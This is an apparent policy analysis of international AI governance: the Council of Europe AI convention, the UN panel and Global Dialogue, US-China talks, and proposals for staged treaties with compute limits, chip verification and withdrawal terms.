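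Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, though these activities must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, and so exempts the unreleased models that safety institutes most want to test. Parties must still exchange information, "as appropriate", about serious risks found in research.

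### How the exemptions came about

In 2020 a Council of Europe committee compared an ordinary convention with a framework convention. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the committee saw three advantages in a framework: it would avoid detailed duties that might be premature, make more states willing to join, and avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation. The first drafts were still fairly strict, covering private companies directly and giving people specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights.

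The Council keeps states' negotiating positions confidential, so Hoxtell relied partly on interviews to reconstruct the bargaining. The United States made clear from the start that it could accept binding rules only on governments' use of AI, because Congress had not given the Biden administration broader powers over companies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported it. The European Commission and PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, wanted the treaty to cover companies by default. The Americans mostly prevailed, but the Commission won a requirement that each party declare publicly how it will deal with companies. In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, Javadi thinks the United States might have walked out without this compromise. Company representatives came to far fewer meetings after the July 2023 draft appeared, which suggests they were no longer very worried about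 the treaty.

The United States wanted the stricter rule on national security, under which the treaty would cover security services. It argued that governments that disregard human rights, such as China's, could then not join without accepting limits on those services. But EU governments, which were insisting on a national security exemption in their own AI Act, gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on the subject, and the United States conceded.

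Each side therefore refused to accept international obligations stricter than its own domestic rules. A weak treaty also mattered little to the EU, because the AI Act would bind its members anyway. Germany, France and several other EU countries said openly that they preferred wide membership to an ambitious text.

### One ratification in two years

The convention's negotiators weakened it to attract a wide membership, which it has not yet gained. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The others are fourteen other Council of Europe members outside the EU, the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026) and in late October was still the only signatory to have done so, according to a Dutch government database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial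 Intelligence*).

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so it does not count toward those three. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the treaty could not enter into force before April 2027, though it probably will eventually. The negotiators weakened the rules on companies largely to accommodate the United States, but Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump.

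The EU, the only government body to ratify the convention, has declared that it will apply the convention to companies by enforcing the AI Act, which EU law already required it to do. The EU can also change the Act. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

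### Whether the convention can grow

Weak duties matter less if a treaty has good ways of adding stronger ones. The AI convention has some of the parts that helped the ozone and climate regimes grow, but in weaker versions:

| Part | Earlier regimes | AI convention |
|---|---|---|
| Conference of the parties | Climate: meets every year | Meets when necessary, or when most parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers ask |
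| Review of whether the duties are enough | Climate: required at the first meeting. Ozone: at least every four years | Parties may consider additions, with no date set |
| Expert advice | Ozone: three permanent panels | The conference may propose ways to involve experts |
| Reports by governments | Climate: emission inventories | Due within two years of joining, then periodically |
| Tighter rules without ratification | Ozone: adjustment, by a two-thirds vote if necessary | None |
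| Protocols | Ozone: procedure in the Vienna Convention | The preamble expects "further instruments" but the treaty has no procedure for them |

Strengthening the treaty by amendment is especially difficult, and it becomes harder as more countries join. The Committee of Ministers, which represents all 46 Council of Europe members whether or not they have joined the treaty, must approve each amendment, and then every party must accept it. If each party independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting an amendment, the chance that all would accept it would be 77 per cent with five parties (0.95⁵) but only 13 per cent with forty (0.95⁴⁰).

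Protocols are a more promising route, because they would bind only the states that ratify them. The lack of a formal procedure for adding protocols need not prevent them, since governments have added two to the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which has similar wording.

Hoxtell describes the convention as open to any state, but once it is in force, a country that did not help negotiate it can join only if every existing party agrees to invite it. China took no part in the negotiations, so any single party could keep it out.

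The convention does show that earlier voluntary agreements can contribute to a treaty. Its definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019 and revised the definition in November 2023. Using an agreed text saved negotiators work and made the treaty easier to fit with other rules. The G7's voluntary code for AI developers, also from 2023, has had less lasting political support. In May 2026, governments updated the system for reporting on it, but the leaders' statements at the G7 summit the next month did not mention the code.

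### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2024 UN members agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text in which they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion among governments. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 and limited them to non-military uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a three-year mandate. It assesses existing research and reports once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the report, has a mandate for only two sessions.

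The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN members together with companies, researchers and campaigners. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and regulators. Most other groups put safety first. A future agreement may have to offer both, just as nuclear safeguards came with access to civilian nuclear technology.

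The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It also warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work.

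Apart from the report, the meeting mainly produced proposals. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of governance, a pledge on child safety and guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. Brookings, an American research institute, and its partners held a closed meeting on 23 July to which experts brought mixed views of the Geneva session. Several saw it as a modest success, partly because it gave poorer countries a real chance to influence the debate, while others found the session abstract.

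The panel has been the more useful of the two so far. Unlike the acid rain and ozone experts, however, it advises a forum that does not negotiate agreements and has one more session, in New York in May 2027. Its findings could still help if governments later start talks elsewhere.

### Rival groupings

Premier Li Qiang of China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, probably with its headquarters there. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperating on innovation and helping countries build their own AI industries, and nothing in their description suggests that it could inspect AI developers or set binding rules. No Western country and few African countries took part. Speakers at the July meeting said that the few high-level signatories came mostly from large emerging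 economies, and that the agreement was more symbolic than a source of clear commitments. China has arguably done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing models that anyone can download.

The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. At its second summit that month, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Some experts at the July meeting feared that the two groupings would further divide AI governance into American and Chinese camps.

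Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. He argued that bureaucratic management would hold back progress and that each country should decide for itself. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had said that international bodies promoted burdensome rules and that China was using those bodies to shape standards. In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the UN panel's members. The United States still sent a White House adviser to speak in Geneva.

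China says that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and wants the UN to play the central role in governing it. Premier Li Qiang warned in 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In a 2023 initiative, China also opposed technological monopolies and barriers to the supply of AI.

Each country's position fits its interests. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. As the leader, the United States has less reason to share decisions, while China would gain from rules against the American export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. China's support for global governance is therefore weak evidence that it would accept strict limits on its own developers.

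### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), the former White House official Ryan Hass calls the talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve.

That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not legally binding, does not define human control and provides no way to check compliance. It also does not mention AI that detects an attack or recommends a response, which could heavily influence a decision that a person formally makes. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, so China's agreement was the new element. Neither government had an obvious reason to hand this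 decision to software, so the promise probably required them to give up little.

In 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi announced in Beijing that official AI talks would resume. Hass expected them to want some progress before their next planned meeting, in Washington in September, and thought the most pressing subject was AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure. R. David Edelman, also a former American official, added the danger that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons. The two governments share an interest in stopping third parties from doing either, much as the superpowers did when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

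Unofficial contacts have been steadier than official ones. Since about 2019, the Brookings Institution and Beijing's Tsinghua University have brought together former officials and experts to discuss AI and national security. These participants can explore ideas before governments have settled their positions, and governments can disown the results. A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together Western and Chinese scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

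The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for about five years when the two presidents made their nuclear statement, and could have helped prepare it. Edelman says only that such meetings in general can supply ideas that officials don't have time to develop.

Edelman also says that the dialogue rests on "mutual interest", not mutual trust. It has survived years of tension, which is good evidence that rivals can start talking before they trust each other. Hass says that some meetings seem to achieve nothing and then the dialogue suddenly becomes more productive, which doesn't fit well with a gradual build-up of trust. Hass expects the official talks to depend on where both governments see a shared danger.

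However, talking requires little trust because it commits neither side to anything. A limit on training powerful models would require more, since a government that kept its promise could fall behind one that secretly broke it. When the United States and the Soviet Union accepted substantial limits on their armies in 1990, they did not have to rely on trust alone because each could inspect the other's forces.

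## Proposals for a staged AI treaty and the objections to them

Several groups of researchers have proposed ways to move from today's declarations to limits on AI that governments can verify. The proposals differ mainly in what governments should do first and what would make them go further.

### Five designs

Most proposals use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models need oversight. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the chips are expensive and specialised enough for inspectors to track. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that treaty proposals usually set lower thresholds, ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. The highest is ten thousand times the lowest, so even people who want a treaty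 disagree widely about how much compute makes a model dangerous.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broad convention with up to nine protocols, on subjects such as sharing AI's benefits and limiting its military use. Governments would adopt the convention and a safety protocol as soon as possible, perhaps starting with a small group of countries. The safety protocol would sort AI systems by their risk to the whole world. Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could develop systems at the next level of risk. Nobody could develop the most dangerous systems until safeguards improved.

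If AI advanced slowly and became easier to control, nearly all systems would need at most a licence. If it advanced quickly without reliable controls, only the joint laboratory could develop many of the most advanced systems, and even it would not train the most powerful ones possible. Neither case would require governments to negotiate a new treaty. But the scheme depends on measuring a model's risk, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that the methods for this are at an early stage. They note that regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage at a nuclear plant to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model with any confidence.

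Villalobos and Maas want a hybrid convention, with specific duties wherever states already agree. The treaty would also list the protocols that its parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. If states could not agree on full verification, they would start with a basic system that the conference of the parties could develop without a protocol. But the specific part might be short, because the evidence of common ground they cite is UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which are much vaguer than a ban.

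*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts from national law. Governments would first require companies to report their largest training runs, and later to assess the risks beforehand, admit auditors to data centres and pass independent tests before release. An international agency would grow out of the safety institutes and check that countries enforced such rules. Only countries that passed its checks could import advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs in a joint project with companies. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, but calls the path incremental and says the first steps have already been taken. But President Trump revoked the American reporting rule in January 2025, and the AI summits that were supposed to develop the agency's standards turned to other subjects.

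Scholefield, Martin and Barten also propose their own treaty, which would allow large training runs on conditions. Safety institutes would examine each model above a compute threshold during training. If they found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause. Unlike Cass-Beggs and colleagues, they make no exception for an international laboratory.

The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They think this halt might have to last for decades.

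| Proposal | First step | Later step | What prompts it | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Convention and safety protocol | More protocols, and tighter limits on riskier systems | Experts' assessment of risk | International agency monitors states and companies |
| Villalobos and Maas | Convention with some specific duties | Protocols listed in the treaty | Deadlines in the treaty | At least a basic system from the start |
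| Belfield | National rules on the largest training runs | International agency, chip agreement and joint project | Rising risk and pressure to close loopholes | Usage reports, then data-centre audits |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Treaty with a compute threshold | Pause in developing a particular model | Safety institutes find an unacceptable risk | Model audits, chip records and inspections |
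| Scher and colleagues | US–China declaration and exchange of information | Ban on large training runs | Growing political will | Chip tracking and inspectors in data centres |

### From a joint declaration to a ban

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty and describe six stages by which the United States and China might reach it. They call these stages a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

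In the first stage, the two presidents declare that they will not use AI for certain purposes and will not be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both governments also start tracking chips and funding verification research.

The second stage adds secure communication channels between senior officials and a confidential yearly report on each side's most consequential AI systems. The reports cover what the systems can do and where the data centres are, but leave out model weights and algorithms. Each government also gives notice of major training runs, much as European armies gave notice of exercises. Notice is useful only if the other side might detect an unannounced run. Satellite images can reveal large data centres but don't show what the chips are computing.

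In the third stage, the two governments lead talks on binding limits and test ways to verify compliance. The treaty takes effect in the fourth stage, banning new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would rule out new training runs of a size that companies have already completed. People could keep using existing models.

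The draft treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. One small hidden group could not break the ban quickly, but a hundred such groups working together could do so in little more than a week if the connections between them were fast enough. The treaty therefore also prohibits some methods of training a model across several sites.

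In the fifth stage, the world uses the pause to work on controlling superintelligence and preparing society for it, and in the sixth it builds superintelligence safely. Until then, any party could use sabotage or even military strikes as a last resort against a country or group trying to build it. None of the ozone, climate or nuclear treaties gives individual parties such a right.

The scenario does not explain how governments would get from the second stage to the fourth. The early promises require little sacrifice, whereas the treaty would require the United States to give up its lead in AI. A government planning to cheat later could easily make the early promises too, as the starting-small model predicts. Scher and colleagues expect governments to take bigger steps as political will grows, but they don't show that the early stages would make it grow.

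The proposal builds on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the book argues much more fully that superintelligence is dangerous than that a treaty is the best remedy or is needed now. Scher and colleagues partly fill this gap. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also argue that governments must act before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use chips as well as how companies train models.

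### What inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could probably verify many agreements, even at short notice, if they gave inspectors enough access. Most of the methods in the paper still need years of research, including many of the less intrusive ones.

Physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in known data centres and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips.

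A chip could also help prove its location. A server would send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 5 milliseconds would show that the chip was no more than about 750 kilometres from the server. But the chip would identify itself with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could send the reply from another machine. This method probably needs chips that are harder to tamper with.

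Verifying what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors could account for computing time, as nuclear inspectors do for plutonium. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, training a model with 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours, less than 4 per cent of the total. Inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the chip-hours to rule out a violation that month.

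One way to check the records is to rerun some of the declared jobs, but this would have to happen in a computing centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets. Another option is to restrict the flow of data between groups of chips, so that the chips can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. They also estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years, and then add it to existing chips.

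Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible source of evidence, followed by remote sensing, then inspections, then devices built into chips. They rate inspections lower than Scher and Thiergart do, perhaps because inspections need little new technology but require a government's permission.

Some of this work has to start long before a treaty, because inspectors may later have to find any chip that a company sells without a record. The work would also be useful if treaty talks failed, since governments could use many of the same tools to enforce their own laws.

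### Whether a treaty can keep up

One objection to a staged treaty is that AI can advance much faster than treaties are made. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Even the Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after its parent convention. The Council of Europe's AI convention was still not in force two years after it opened for signature, and it creates no duties aimed specifically at general-purpose AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

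Delay also weakens a compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. The Kyoto Protocol took just over seven years to enter into force. If an AI treaty took as long, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 2,200 (3⁷) at that rate, so a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow a model that would have needed about 2 × 10²⁷ when the negotiators chose the limit. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to ban some research on algorithms, a restriction they call "normally a bad idea".

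Governments could save time by negotiating the first protocol together with the convention, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest, though they would still have to ratify both. They could also let a smaller body change the thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues would give this power to the safety institutes, and they cite researchers who want a review as often as every couple of months. In the superintelligence treaty, a technical body could change the thresholds unless an executive council vetoed the change. The council would at first include only the United States and China, and it could amend the treaty without the other parties' consent. This would be faster than the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, but the two rivals could block each other, and other countries would have to accept whatever they decided.

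A third reply is to prepare plans that governments can adopt in a crisis. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* recommends narrow plans in separate parts, so that leaders at an emergency summit can accept some without the rest. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want measures ready in advance, so that governments don't improvise bad ones. But the crisis itself could be an irreversible disaster, or could come after a dangerous model has already spread.

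### Great powers that refuse

Leicht's main objection is that neither the United States nor China has enough reason to sign. The United States can regulate its own companies, needs little from other countries on AI, and would distrust any plan led by China. Both governments would have to show inspectors secrets that they increasingly regard as vital to national security. Countries such as Britain and Germany have too little influence over the two leading countries to bring them together.

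American policy since 2025 largely supports this view, although Trump and Xi have agreed to resume official talks. Belfield proposes access to advanced chips as the main incentive to join. That could persuade many countries, but hardly the United States, which controls much of the supply, and it will matter less to China as China makes more of its own chips.

Leicht also warns that governments may reopen early agreements when they realise how much AI matters. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on product safety. When AI became a major political issue, heads of government took over from the officials who had made the early compromises, and the law nearly failed. A modest AI treaty could be put at risk in the same way.

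Great powers sometimes drop their objections. Leicht cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships once Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need of more ships. The Soviet Union reversed its position on nuclear safeguards in 1963 and on military inspections in the 1980s. Early agreements did little to cause those reversals, but officials who already had tested procedures could act faster when the reversals came. The great powers' present refusal is therefore a weak argument against research on verification, which costs little and is useful in many situations, but a better argument against expecting a joint declaration to lead to a ban.

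### Using up political attention

Presidents and ministers can give serious attention to only a few international problems at a time. If they give that attention to a weak AI agreement, they may consider the matter settled. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge this risk.

Supporters of a staged AI treaty propose that the treaty itself schedule the next negotiations. This can work, since the climate convention's compulsory review helped produce the Kyoto Protocol. But a deadline cannot make governments agree, and after the Seoul summit they missed the one for setting shared risk thresholds.

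Another answer is to choose first steps that need more time from officials than from leaders. Scholefield and colleagues list several that countries could take without a treaty, including security audits, checks on large customers of cloud-computing companies, and mandatory reporting of harm caused by AI. They think the public may support strict rules only after seeing real harm, so the reports could also build support for a treaty. The superintelligence scenario, by contrast, starts with a presidential declaration, which uses up leaders' attention on promises that require little of them.

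### Small rules in existing bodies

Some critics think a general AI treaty is the wrong goal. Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won't Fix AI's Global Governance Gaps* compares two efforts on cybersecurity, one of which is the UN's talks on how states should behave in cyberspace. The talks began in 1998 and took until 2015 to establish that international law applies to cyberspace. They broke down in 2017 and then split into two rival groups. The article's author, who represented South Korea at the talks in 2021 and 2022, recalls that many delegates cared more about opposing their rivals' proposals than about finding common ground.

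A UN body that sets vehicle standards took up the cybersecurity of cars in 2018 and approved a regulation in 2020. Japan and South Korea soon adopted it, and the body later extended it to motorcycles. The article concludes that governments should update the existing rules for each industry instead of building new frameworks for AI.

Governments could adopt the car regulation within two years because they already had a framework, a 1958 agreement on vehicle standards that lets them add regulations by vote and bring them into force without ratification. This weakens the case for using the regulation as an argument against frameworks. Carmakers also wanted a common standard because it made exporting easier, and no country gained much by secretly breaking it, whereas a limit on training powerful models would give states a strong reason to cheat.

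Rules for particular industries can make AI safer in cars, hospitals and banks, but they would not stop a company from training a model that was dangerous in itself, which is what the staged treaties are meant to prevent. Governments can adopt both, and they can pass industry rules without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

### How an AI agreement might end

Governments may be more willing to accept limits if they know how the limits could end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole agreement because it had achieved its purpose. These agreements mainly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

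All the possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit have problems. A period without serious accidents would be easy to recognise, but it might show only that the permitted models were too weak to cause one. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident deliberately. An expert panel could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might not accept its judgement. A fixed end date is simple, but companies could spend the final years preparing to race.

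Finke therefore recommends that governments impose limits first and decide later how to relax them. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which the parties would have to approve. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The Vienna Convention did the reverse and left the restrictions for later. Finke's limits would protect the world from AI during the negotiations, but a government that wanted them to end would only have to withhold its agreement and wait.

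The proposals also differ on how a state could leave. Finke suggests four months' notice, because companies have built a leading data centre in about that time, and a member might need to respond quickly if an outsider started to catch up. Scher and colleagues want twelve months, during which the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. A government leaving in order to race would be unlikely to do that voluntarily. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

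Earlier arms treaties give little reason to think that setting a particular duration will keep a major power committed. The Washington Naval Treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan gave notice. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences had no end date, but the United States left it in 2002. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a fixed term, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia had suspended its participation. A notice period can give the remaining members time to respond, but only if the departing state observes it.
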